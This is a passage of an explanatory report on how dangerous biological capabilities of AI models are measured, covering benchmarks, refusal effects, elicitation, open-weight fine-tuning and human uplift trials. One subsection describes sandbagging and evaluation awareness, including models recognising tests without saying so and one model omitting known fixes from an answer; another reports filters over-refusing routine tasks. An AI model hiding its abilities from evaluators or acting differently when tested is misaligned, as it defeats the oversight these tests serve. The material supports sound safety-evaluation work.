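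ProtocolQA shows an even sharper contrast between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. In the multiple-choice version, one of the options names the planted error, so the model only has to recognise it. OpenAI rewrote the questions so that the model must find the error and explain how to fix it in its own words. By mid-2025, Epoch AI counted LAB-Bench, which includes the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, as largely saturated. On OpenAI's open-ended version, the expert baseline is 54%, and GPT-5.3 Codex, from early 2026, scored 43.8%. One developer could therefore accurately report that its model had nearly saturated ProtocolQA, while another accurately reported that its model still scored below experts.

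The open-ended version is closer to real use, because a person with a failed experiment doesn't have four explanations to choose from, but someone has to mark the answers. For World Class Bio, which has 96 open-ended questions on rare specialist knowledge, markers use a list of points that an answer must contain and points that it must not. A lenient marker could raise every score without any change in the models. Developers who use a second model as the marker should therefore report how often it agrees with human markers. STREAM, the reporting checklist that Reed and colleagues applied, includes this item.

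Refusals can also distort a score. If a model declines 90 of 100 questions and gets 7 of the other 10 right, it scores 7% if refusals count as wrong answers and 70% if the tester leaves them out. The first figure doesn't show what the model knows, and the second depends on ten questions that may be easier or less sensitive than the rest. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 declined more than 90% of the questions in SecureBio's test on human pathogens but outscored GPT-5.5 on the few it answered.

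Counting refusals as wrong answers can reverse a ranking. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.4 declined about 16% of the questions and scored 57.2% on the others, ahead of GPT-5.5's 53.2%. If refusals counted as wrong answers, GPT-5.4 would fall to about 48% and GPT-5.5, which declined about 5%, would be ahead. These scores alone therefore don't establish which model has more knowledge of rare biology.

### Leakage into training data

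A model might also score well because its training text included the benchmark's questions and answers, and it repeats the answers from memory. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20% of a benchmark's questions and can work out 60% of the rest. It will score 68%, eight points more than it would on new questions of the same kind.

Li and colleagues warn that models had probably read many of the open-access papers used to write WMDP's biology questions, so a model could recognise the right answer without understanding it. Their comparison with the 122 removed questions can't rule this out, because those questions came from the same writing process. The risk has grown since 2024 because newer models may have seen the benchmark's questions during training, which the first models tested on it could not have.

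Memorisation is less of a problem for a test of knowledge than for a test of troubleshooting. A model that has memorised a hazardous fact can still give it to someone who asks. But a beginner's failed experiment will rarely match a published example, so a model that has memorised many solved cases may be unable to help with a new one.

SecureBio recommends that test-writers keep some questions private and check whether models do worse on them than on the public ones. It also recommends putting a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters, into the files so that developers can find the test in their training data and remove it. Li and colleagues suggest writing questions from papers published after a model's training ended.

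Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from judging it. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning, or how detailed an answer had to be. None of the three company reports they examined gave a sample question from any benchmark. A single example, with any pathogen's name removed, would help readers considerably and reveal almost no sensitive information.

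### Saturation

The rise in scores goes well beyond these three benchmarks. Epoch AI plotted results on eleven tests or sections of tests, ranging from exam-style biology to interpreting figures. It took much of the data from two wider comparisons published in 2025, by Lennart Justen and by Sunishchal Dev and colleagues at RAND. In early 2023, models mostly scored below the expert baselines. By mid-2025, they clearly exceeded those baselines and were rapidly approaching a perfect score on most of the tests, with VCT the main exception.

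A leaked answer key or badly written questions might explain a surprising result on one benchmark, but they are unlikely to explain similar results on tests by several different groups. However, all of these tests consist of written questions, so if success on paper is a poor guide to success in a laboratory, more tests of the same kind would not show it.

Once a benchmark is saturated, its average score obscures the remaining differences between models. On an imaginary 100-question test, every recent model might get the same 80 questions right and the same 10 wrong, so only the other 10 separate the models. If an older model answers 2 of those correctly and a newer one answers 8, their overall scores are 82% and 88%. The improvement looks small, although the newer model answered four times as many of those 10 questions correctly.

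The RAND report *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory to find those questions. Exam boards use the same family of methods. In a common version, the chance that a model with ability *θ* answers a question correctly is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))). Here *b* is the question's difficulty, so a model whose ability equals *b* has an even chance of success, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. Analysts estimate abilities, difficulties and *a* values together from a table of which models answered which questions correctly. A question that every model gets right has a difficulty far below their abilities and can't help to rank them.

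They find that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks are no longer informative, but that some still separate the best models. They also find that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that should, in theory, be relevant to real-world risks. This is more worrying than the average scores suggest, because small changes in a saturated score could hide progress on the tasks that matter most. However, the statistical method can show only that a task is difficult and separates models, so whether the task is relevant to an attack is still a judgement about biology.

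Test-writers can also replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one. SecureBio thinks this is tolerable because most benchmarks last for a few generations of models. If some models have scores on both tests, analysts can link the results into a continuous record. SecureBio's public dashboard includes a combined index of this kind, built with the same method as Epoch AI's index of general AI capabilities. But each replacement leaves researchers less time to find out whether scores on the old test predicted anything beyond the test.

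### Experts write the questions

A model's score on questions written by experts may overstate how much the model would help a novice, and many threat models are about novices. Virologists wrote the VCT questions, and a virologist who writes a troubleshooting question has already done part of the troubleshooting by noticing that something went wrong, deciding which details matter and choosing the image that shows the problem. A novice might not realise that the experiment had failed, or might leave out the crucial detail when describing it. The novice would then have to decide whether to trust the model's answer and carry it out by hand.

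A VCT score might also understate how much a model helps. The benchmark gives the model one attempt at a fixed question, whereas a user can ask what to check next, report back and try again. VCT also gives no credit for a question if the model identifies the real cause of a failure but wrongly endorses one other statement, even though its answer might have saved the experiment. Nobody can tell from a VCT score alone which of these effects is larger, which is one reason researchers now give the questions to novices with and without a model.

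The expert baseline doesn't show how much the model helps a novice either. It compares the model with a virologist, but a novice without the model would usually use a search engine. A model could outscore every virologist and still add little for novices who can't ask it the right question.

### Why a low score says more than a high one

Failing an anatomy exam is more conclusive than passing it. A student who fails isn't ready to operate on anyone, but one who passes may not be ready either, because surgery takes judgement and steady hands as well as knowledge of anatomy.

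Li and colleagues likewise argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine that knowledge into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. Epoch AI concludes from the benchmarks it reviewed that poor results are a good sign that a model adds minimal risk, while good results are highly ambiguous.

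This reasoning holds only if the attacker needs the tested ability from the model. A trained virologist could do without help troubleshooting and still use the model for something else, so a low VCT score would not rule out the model helping that attacker. The testers must also have tried hard to bring out the model's full ability, and the score must be low by the right standard.

A score of 35% would be poor in most exams, but o1's 35% on VCT is well above the virologists' average. Reed and colleagues describe performance below the level of human experts as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. This threshold is convenient but may be too generous. Suppose that novices working alone would score 5% on a test, experts 22% and a model 20%. The model would score below the experts but could still answer four times as many questions as the novices it might be helping. For a threat model about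 novices, the threshold for ruling out a contribution should be closer to what novices score on their own.

The best models no longer get low scores. GPT-5.5 exceeded the expert scores on all four question-and-answer benchmarks that SecureBio gave it. For models like this, the tests now offer little reassurance and can give only ambiguous results. The tests remain useful for smaller models, for models whose developers have tried to remove hazardous knowledge, and for sub-capabilities that nobody has yet tested well.

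High scores on some benchmarks are more worrying than on others. A perfect score on WMDP would show that a model knows many facts, most of which a determined person could look up. Epoch AI gives more weight to scores above the expert baseline on VCT, because its questions are difficult and depend on practical virology know-how. Epoch AI remains sceptical about inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions, but it largely agreed with Anthropic's precautionary decision about Claude Opus 4.

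### SecureBio's defence of benchmarks

SecureBio accepts most of these criticisms but still thinks benchmarks are the best evidence readily available, because they are cheap, repeatable and comparable. Giving an existing test to a new model costs a fraction of what the test cost to develop, so testers can have results before the model is released.

The claim about cost is convincing, but whether scores are comparable depends on how people use the test. All three companies that Reed and colleagues examined reported some version of VCT, but they differed in the format, the question set and whether they included human scores, so the published figures were not comparable. SecureBio's dashboard avoids this by running every model under identical conditions. Comparisons of models from different companies should use scores from a single tester where possible.

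SecureBio also acknowledges that incentives change once a score affects decisions. If a high score on a dangerous-capability test brings expensive safeguards, a developer has a reason to want a lower score, and could train the model to do badly on the test while its underlying ability continued to grow. Most commercial benchmarks have the opposite problem, because developers want high scores on them.

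SecureBio proposes connecting benchmarks to trials through what it calls "correlates of uplift". Vaccine researchers sometimes measure antibodies in the blood instead of waiting to see who falls ill, because earlier trials have shown which antibody levels go with protection. Similarly, researchers could study the conversations that participants in a laboratory trial had with a model, identify where its advice helped or failed, and check whether its scores on benchmark questions about the same methods show the same pattern. If they do, the benchmark could stand in for a more expensive trial when the next model comes out.

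Vaccine researchers could link test results to protection only after trials in which some people were protected and others were not. SecureBio considers only one laboratory trial of uplift so far large enough. Researchers would need several more, with different models, to find out whether a ten-point rise on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) goes with many more successful experiments or with none.

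## Checking whether a low score reflects low ability

A low score is reassuring only if the test drew out the model's full ability. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example from OpenAI's model gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. On a set of written questions about planning biological attacks, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge. OpenAI's researchers then trained a private copy to stop refusing and to do well at biology, and it outscored human experts.

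Most cases are less extreme, but tests still usually underestimate a model's ability. Testers see only what their own prompts, tools and training bring out. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore calls a developer's result a lower bound, because outsiders with better software or more computing power are likely to get more from the same model. Leaked answers can inflate a score, though, so it is not always a lower bound.

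### What holds scores down

Anthropic deals with refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version, a copy of the model without its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, refusals tended to lower results in red-teaming, uplift trials and the automated tests on known weapons, so several scores come from an earlier, helpful-only version. Even that version occasionally refused or did poorly on a small fraction of the biology tasks.

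Anthropic thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions. That is easy to accept for CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, because the company already treats the model as having reached it. A few lost points could matter more for CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, because there Anthropic is ruling out a capability. Red-teamers also found scaling errors and guessed figures in the helpful-only version's advice, and Anthropic says such flaws may be more pronounced in that version than in the finished model.

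Missing tools can also lower a score. Wallace and colleagues report that web browsing substantially improved models' results in OpenAI's earlier biological-risk tests.

Computing time can also affect a model's score. Anthropic recently updated its software for running the Virology Capabilities Test so that testers can set how much newer models reason before they answer. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% with the old software. With the new software, Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. A gap of three or four points is too small to rank two models if the testers used different software.

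*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about one test configuration unless it specifies the elicitation method. It cites a finding by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, that elicitation made much more difference than switching model versions on some multi-step tasks.

How hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities depends on the threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's policy that testers' resources should match those of the relevant attackers. The reviewers gave the policy 75% on this point, partly because it did not specify those resources. For a lone beginner with a chatbot subscription, good prompts and web search may be enough. For a well-funded team, testers should also give the model specialised training, because the team could do the same.

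### Models that may hide what they can do

A model can deliberately score below its ability, just as a pupil who wants to stay out of the advanced class can fail the placement test on purpose. Researchers call this *sandbagging*, and asking more questions of the same kind won't expose it.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that behavioural tests can't set an upper limit on a model's ability unless the model cooperates. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability. Pushing such a model harder would not help, but an evaluator that draws finer distinctions might. The paper also predicts that adding random noise to a concealing model's internal numbers would recover its hidden answers. The argument establishes that concealment is possible in principle, but not that any current model does it.

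Developers look for sandbagging mainly by reading transcripts. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the subjects investigated. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, according to a passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

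Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a similar audit of 850 transcripts, 500 of them from automated tests on known weapons. The grading model rated 18 above the minimum for sandbagging or general strangeness. In 16 of these, all from tests of computer security or AI research, Opus 5 had found a way to score more points but decided that using it would be cheating. In one of the other two, it thought of limitations and possible fixes for its answer to a biology task, then left them out. Anthropic saw no sandbagging that would have affected the results. Its audit of Mythos 5.1, which covered another 500 transcripts from the tests on known weapons and 300 from tests of computer security, found none either.

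If 500 randomly chosen transcripts contain no visible sandbagging, the true rate of visible sandbagging is probably below 0.6% (the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size). Sandbagging that rare would barely change an average score. The audits are therefore good evidence against sandbagging that a grader can see, but they can't measure how much a grader would miss.

A grader may not notice that a model has recognised a test. When AISI tested whether Opus 5 would sabotage safety research, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of runs. But when AISI asked it to tell real usage data from synthetic copies, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for the older Claude Opus 4.7. AISI cautions that models may be able to act on such recognition without mentioning it. These were not biology tests, but a list of exam questions about dangerous viruses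 is presumably at least as easy to recognise.

Anthropic also uses a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. When the company applied it to transcripts its monitoring had flagged, it found cases where Mythos 5.1 seemed to treat a situation as a test without saying so. thezvi predicts that later Claude models will get better at spotting tests and mention them less often, which would make transcript audits less informative.

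For now, a low biology score is more likely to result from refusals or poor test conditions than from sandbagging, because developers have repeatedly observed those problems but have not found sandbagging in their biology tests. A company that relies on a low score should still report how it checked for sandbagging.

### Questions to ask about a published result

The table answers five questions about Anthropic's tests of Opus 5. The last three answers are for a single test, in which the model studied measurements of RNA sequences and then designed new sequences.

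| Question | Why it matters | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did they test? | An early version may lack abilities that the finished model has | Several, from different points in training; Anthropic reported the highest score on each test |
| Were the safeguards on or off? | A refusal can look like a failure | Off in the helpful-only version, which was among those tested |
| Which tools and how much time did it have? | Users may have more of both | Scientific software, a graphics processor and two hours of tool use |
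| How many attempts did it get? | A user can try again | Eight |
| Who ran the test? | A developer has a stake in the result, while outsiders may have less access | Anthropic ran it; Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, graded the designs |

Reporting the highest of several scores will overstate a model's ability if the differences between them are partly luck. When the purpose is to rule out a danger, overstating ability is safer than understating it.

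A model's score can depend very much on how many attempts it gets. If a model averages 20% on single attempts, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^8, or about 83%. The higher figure applies to a user who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Beginners often can't, so the average may better reflect what they would get.

Expert testers may also get more from a model than beginners would. Anthropic writes that getting the most scientific help from a model is "challenging and error-prone" even for experienced researchers. Trials with people would have to test whether ordinary users can do it.

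### Why refusal rates don't measure ability

Refusal benchmarks measure whether a model will answer, which a developer can change without changing the model's knowledge. *BioTIER* has 398 prompts that a model should refuse for ordinary users and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. SecureBio's researchers gave both sets to 52 models, which refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the first set. The graders checked whether a reply contained the information requested but not whether that information was correct, so a wrong answer counted the same as a right one.

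The researchers retested four of the models within weeks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the high-risk prompts had risen by 28 percentage points, GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12, while Claude Opus 4.8's had barely changed. Almost all of Gemini's refusals now came from a filter around the model, rather than from the model itself as before. The models' knowledge of biology probably had not changed much, so a published refusal rate can go out of date while a capability score for the same model still holds.

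*BioSecBench-Refusal* tests whether models can distinguish legitimate research from hidden hazards. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software running it, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the 61 routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the 46 red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, which blocked requests before the model processed them. For example, filters stopped GPT-5.5 on 40% of the routine tasks, while the model declined 4%. The routine tasks often contained words such as "pathogen", which may have set off the filters.

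A model that complies with a red-team task may be willing to help with something dangerous, or it may have failed to recognize the danger. In the second case, a low refusal rate is a sign of low ability, and treating it only as a measure of willingness would overstate how willing the model is to help with dangerous tasks.

In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what models produce when they do comply. Their test, SPIKE-Bench, has 631 prompts that ask for toxin-like proteins. Software checks whether the model complied, whether the resulting sequence resembles a natural protein, and whether another program predicts it would be toxic. The risk score is the share of prompts whose output passes all three checks, and it ranged from 0% to 50.7% across 32 models.

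Refusal rates barely correlated with these risk scores (−0.05, where −1 would mean that the models that refused most always scored lowest). GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the prompts and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, but their risk scores were nearly the same, at 24.1% and 24.4%. Ten models refused no prompts, and some scored close to zero because they could not write a plausible protein.

All five models that refused more than 90% of the prompts had risk scores of 1.1% or less, so refusing nearly everything did keep the score down. But among the other 27, models that refused more tended to have higher risk scores, contrary to the overall correlation. Quan and colleagues attribute this to ability, since the models that refused some requests were also generally better at writing protein sequences.

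The computed risk score is itself a proxy. Quan and colleagues state that passing their checks does not show that anyone could make the protein, that it would fold correctly in a living thing, or that it would be potent. The toxicity program scores a sequence only by its mix of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins). The test may also underestimate some models' ability, because each model got only one attempt per prompt and the open-weight ones had a limit on reply length.

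### Testing models that anyone can modify

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run it on their own computers and train it further. The developer can't keep a filter on every copy or stop users from removing the model's tendency to refuse. A test of the released version with its safeguards on is therefore weak evidence of what a determined person could eventually get from it.

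OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts this and argues that developers should test a reasonable range of ways a malicious person could modify the model. Wallace and colleagues did so before gpt-oss was released. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained private copies of gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests and to perform as well as possible at biology, and compared them with other open-weight models and with OpenAI's o3, which was available only through the company.

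"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that the modified gpt-oss was less capable overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged below its High threshold. It also concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model did not reach High. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

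This is much better rule-out evidence than a test of the released version would have been, though OpenAI was judging its own model against its own threshold. The researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. That would exaggerate how much gpt-oss added beyond them, which strengthens the second conclusion but not the first, which depends on OpenAI having been right about o3.

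The timing of such a test also matters because the developer of a hosted model can tighten its filters after discovering a problem, but OpenAI can't recall the published weights of gpt-oss. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* therefore calls for developers to do elicitation testing before they release open weights. Even a test done before release covers only the methods the testers had. OpenAI used its best training techniques of 2025, and people who downloaded gpt-oss can apply newer ones.

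## Measuring whether a model helps people on written tasks

Uplift studies measure what users gain from a model, which even a thorough test of the model alone does not. Most uplift studies with written tasks randomly assign participants to use either a model plus the internet or the internet alone. Participants then submit written work, such as a plan or a set of answers, and specialists grade it, ideally without knowing who had the model.

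Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may be more determined or better with computers, and so might have done better anyway. Giving both groups internet access stops researchers from crediting the model with facts that a search would have turned up. Blind marking keeps the specialists' expectations out of the scores, but it can fail if model-assisted writing is easy to recognise. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that answers written with models were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. A specialist marking a hundred answers might well learn to guess which group each one came from.

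### Two trials from 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the RAND exercise, in which teams of three researchers played malicious groups such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Each team had seven weeks to write an attack plan, and each member could work up to 80 hours. The main comparison involved twelve teams. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, one also had a model the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet and a second model, LLM B. Both models dated from summer 2023 and had their safeguards on.

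Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They then met for two days, heard the reasons behind each plan's highest and lowest scores, and scored the plans again. The researchers combined each plan's biology and operations scores to measure its overall viability.

Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for plans written without one. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The specialists judged none of the plans satisfactory.

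However, twelve teams are too few for a precise estimate. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The trial is therefore decent evidence that these models did not greatly improve the plans, but it can't rule out a modest benefit. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they could have detected only a difference of about one point or more.

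Safeguards also affected the result. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet, and one team found it hard to use even as a research assistant. LLM B answered more readily, but its users spent time getting it to answer and then checking the answers. A group with an unrestricted model might have done better.

Three extra teams all had access to a model, but their scores differed widely. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they came last and third from last among the 15 teams. The third, whose members were skilled at getting round safeguards, scored highest, with 5.24. However, only four specialists marked its plan, and they did not hold the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers attribute this team's success in biology mainly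 to careful reading of academic papers, and conclude that the choice of people probably made more difference than access to a model.

Walsh (2024) objects in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND presented the result as showing that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by non-state groups, although the trial measured only planning. The report is more careful in places, stating that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

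OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 experts with biology PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants worked alone on five tasks, covering the stages from ideation to release, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Only the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, and neither version could browse the web.

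Biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and marked the answers out of ten without knowing who had used GPT-4. Experts with access to the model scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

This trial can't show whether experts get more out of a model than students do, because the two groups used different versions. The students' smaller gain could be due to refusals as much as inexperience.

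The answers also became slightly more complete, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI cautions that writing style may explain part of this increase, since language models produce long, detailed answers, while people who search the web don't always write down everything they find. The company found no evidence that GPT-4 saved people time.

Critics disputed whether the gains fell short of statistical significance. Walsh explains that the researchers applied a correction that made the threshold for significance stricter, and that the results would have been significant without it. Researchers usually make such corrections when they test many outcomes. If they test ten independent outcomes and accept a 5% risk of a false positive on each, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10).

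The correction is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, but it makes a real effect easier to miss, which is the worse mistake in a test for danger. The correction does not change the size of the gain. It would be more useful to know whether a gain of 0.88 points matters, but OpenAI admitted that it did not know. As a rough check, it counted the people who scored at least eight out of ten. More people with GPT-4 reached that score on almost every task, but again the differences were not statistically significant.

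Both results are now out of date. By June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of the company's o3 model to fall into its high-risk category for biology (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI also adopted a policy of prevention, writing in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it is unacceptable to wait for a biological incident before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

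Opinion at RAND had changed too. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They base this on examples of what newer models can do, not on a comparison between groups. Such examples can show that a model gives useful guidance, but not how much better its users would do than people with a search engine.

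### Ratios and differences

The 2024 trials reported gains in points, but later ones have often reported ratios, and the choice can change how a result looks. Suppose a model raises the share of people who complete one task from 2% to 8%, and the share who complete another from 20% to 80%. Both increases are fourfold, but out of every 100 people, the model enables 6 more to complete the first task and 60 more to complete the second.

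If the stages of an attack are independent, help that raises the chance of success at one stage raises the chance of completing the whole attack by the same ratio. Estimating how many more attacks would succeed also requires the success rate without help. Suppose that 1,000 people try, and that each has a 1% chance of getting through all the other stages. A fourfold increase from 2% to 8% at this stage raises the expected number of successful attacks from 0.2 to 0.8, while a fourfold increase from 20% to 80% raises it from 2 to 8.

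The ratio of two groups' success rates is unstable when few people in the control group succeed. If 8% of people with a model complete a task, compared with one person in a control group of 50 (2%), the rate with the model is four times as high. If a second person in the control group had succeeded by luck, it would have been twice as high, but the difference would have fallen only from six percentage points to four.

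A high control-group score limits how large the ratio between the two groups' scores can be. If scores can't exceed 100%, people using the model can score at most five times as high as a control group that scores 20%, but at most twice as high as one that scores 50%.

In Anthropic's 2025 written trial of Claude Opus 4, about acquiring biological weapons, the threshold for significant additional risk may have been impossible to reach. The control group scored 25% with the internet alone, and the threshold was a fivefold increase. Epoch AI asked whether this meant that people with the model would have to score 125%. If the maximum was 100%, the largest possible increase was fourfold. Anthropic did not publish the range, so Epoch AI allows that scores above 100% may have been possible.

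Anthropic also gave a figure of 0.8 for "raw uplift". Epoch AI suggests that this was the gap between the two groups' scores divided by the score of the group with the model. If so, the figure is equivalent to the fivefold threshold, because when the control group scores *c* and the group with the model scores 5*c*, the raw uplift is (5*c* − *c*) / 5*c* = 0.8. If the control group scores 25%, even a perfect score by the group with the model would give a raw uplift of only 0.75.

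Even if people could reach it, a threshold set as a fixed ratio would make the verdict on a model depend heavily on how capable the control group happened to be. If the control group had scored 5%, people with the model would have crossed the fivefold threshold by scoring 25%, which is what Anthropic's actual control group scored without a model.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with novices found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4. Anthropic made that decision because it could not rule out the danger, so it did not need to find a fivefold increase. The fivefold threshold would have been a serious problem if Anthropic had used it to declare the model safe.

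Anthropic has not published its marking scheme, so outsiders can't tell what someone had to write to score 25%. According to a passage that Epoch AI quotes, the company was unsure how uplift in such a trial translates into the real world and relied on a probabilistic model to estimate it. It has since run trials with PhD biologists as well.

### Novices with several models

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI or SecureBio, tested whether novices could use models that score high on benchmarks to score high themselves. They used eight sets of tasks, including questions from VCT and LAB-Bench, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest task. Participants with access to models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. The models had safeguards.

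The main result of Zhang and colleagues' study is an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) for the accuracy of novices with models compared with novices without them. This is not the same as being 4.16 times as accurate, because odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For example, a rise in the chance of success from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, from 0.25 to 4, but only quadruples the chance itself. In the study, adjusted accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high.

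The size of the benefit varied a lot between tasks. The table gives average scores on four of them.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | +22.6 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | +30.9 points |
| Coding task on gene fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | +61.1 points |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 points |

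VCT has the largest ratio, but of the three tasks on which models helped, it has the smallest gain in points. A writer could therefore emphasise the virology result by quoting the ratio or play it down by quoting the difference.

Long-Form Virology, a series of linked design problems, was the only one of the eight task sets on which novices with models did not do better than novices without them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the key research paper, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, much of the models' value on other tasks may have come from finding information, and a novice who already had the right paper would gain less. But their analysis of what participants wrote suggests that correcting major errors mattered more than gathering information. They also accidentally left a required instruction out of the version they gave to people, so this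 result deserves less weight than the others.

The results on the written tests come from only ten of the trial's 57 participants. These ten had studied subjects such as English, film and psychology, and answered questions from six benchmarks over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so the researchers did not randomise them. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models on the coding tasks and Long-Form Virology.

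Alternating has the advantage of comparing people with themselves, which removes many of the differences between individuals. But ten people are a small sample for drawing conclusions about novices in general, however many questions each one answers. The participants also knew when they had a model. Most were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers, so they may not have tried as hard on the questions they answered without one. A difference in effort alone seems unlikely to explain the rise from 5.1% to 27.7% on VCT, but it could have exaggerated the rise.

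The novices using models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. They scored 27.7% on VCT, compared with 22.2% for experts, and 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 31.0%. On the fourth, a test of molecular biology, they scored 25.3% and experts scored 32.5%.

The experts had no help from models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on these three tests. The extra time can't fully explain how well novices with models did, since novices without models had it too and scored only 5.1% on VCT. But experts given an hour and a half might have stayed ahead, so the comparison doesn't establish that a novice with a model is as good as a virologist.

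More surprisingly, novices who used models often did worse than the models did alone, so many would have scored higher by copying a model's answers. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as novices who used them. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5% and novices who used them scored 42.2%.

Part of the problem seems to be that novices didn't know when to trust the models. About 83% of those with access tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A novice who checks an answer without being able to judge it may replace a correct answer with a mistake.

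A benchmark score could overstate or understate what a novice gets from a model. On these tests, scores mostly overstated it, even though participants could spend much longer on a question than a model does in a standard test. Participants recorded their best guess every 30 minutes, and on most of the tests those with models improved with the extra time, while those without barely did. Novices could also narrow the gap with the models by learning to rely on them more, even if the models didn't improve.

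Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many fields, appears to be an exception. Novices with models scored 27.8% on the questions used in the trial, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. The researchers suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. But a few participants found some of the exam's questions posted in full online, which could also explain the higher score. Although the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early for that reason, the result is still weak evidence that novices added anything of their own.

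Nearly 90% of participants with access to models did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations.

The trial does not fully support that conclusion. Many of the questions resemble ordinary research, and VCT deliberately left out anything overtly hazardous. Someone who asked openly for help with an attack would probably meet more refusals. On the other hand, the participants could switch to another model whenever one refused, as a real attacker could. In SecureBio's testing, Claude Opus 4 declined more than 90% of the questions on human pathogens, but only 11% of the participants used Opus 4. Strict safeguards on one model would have done little to stop people who could use many others.

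### What a graded plan leaves untested

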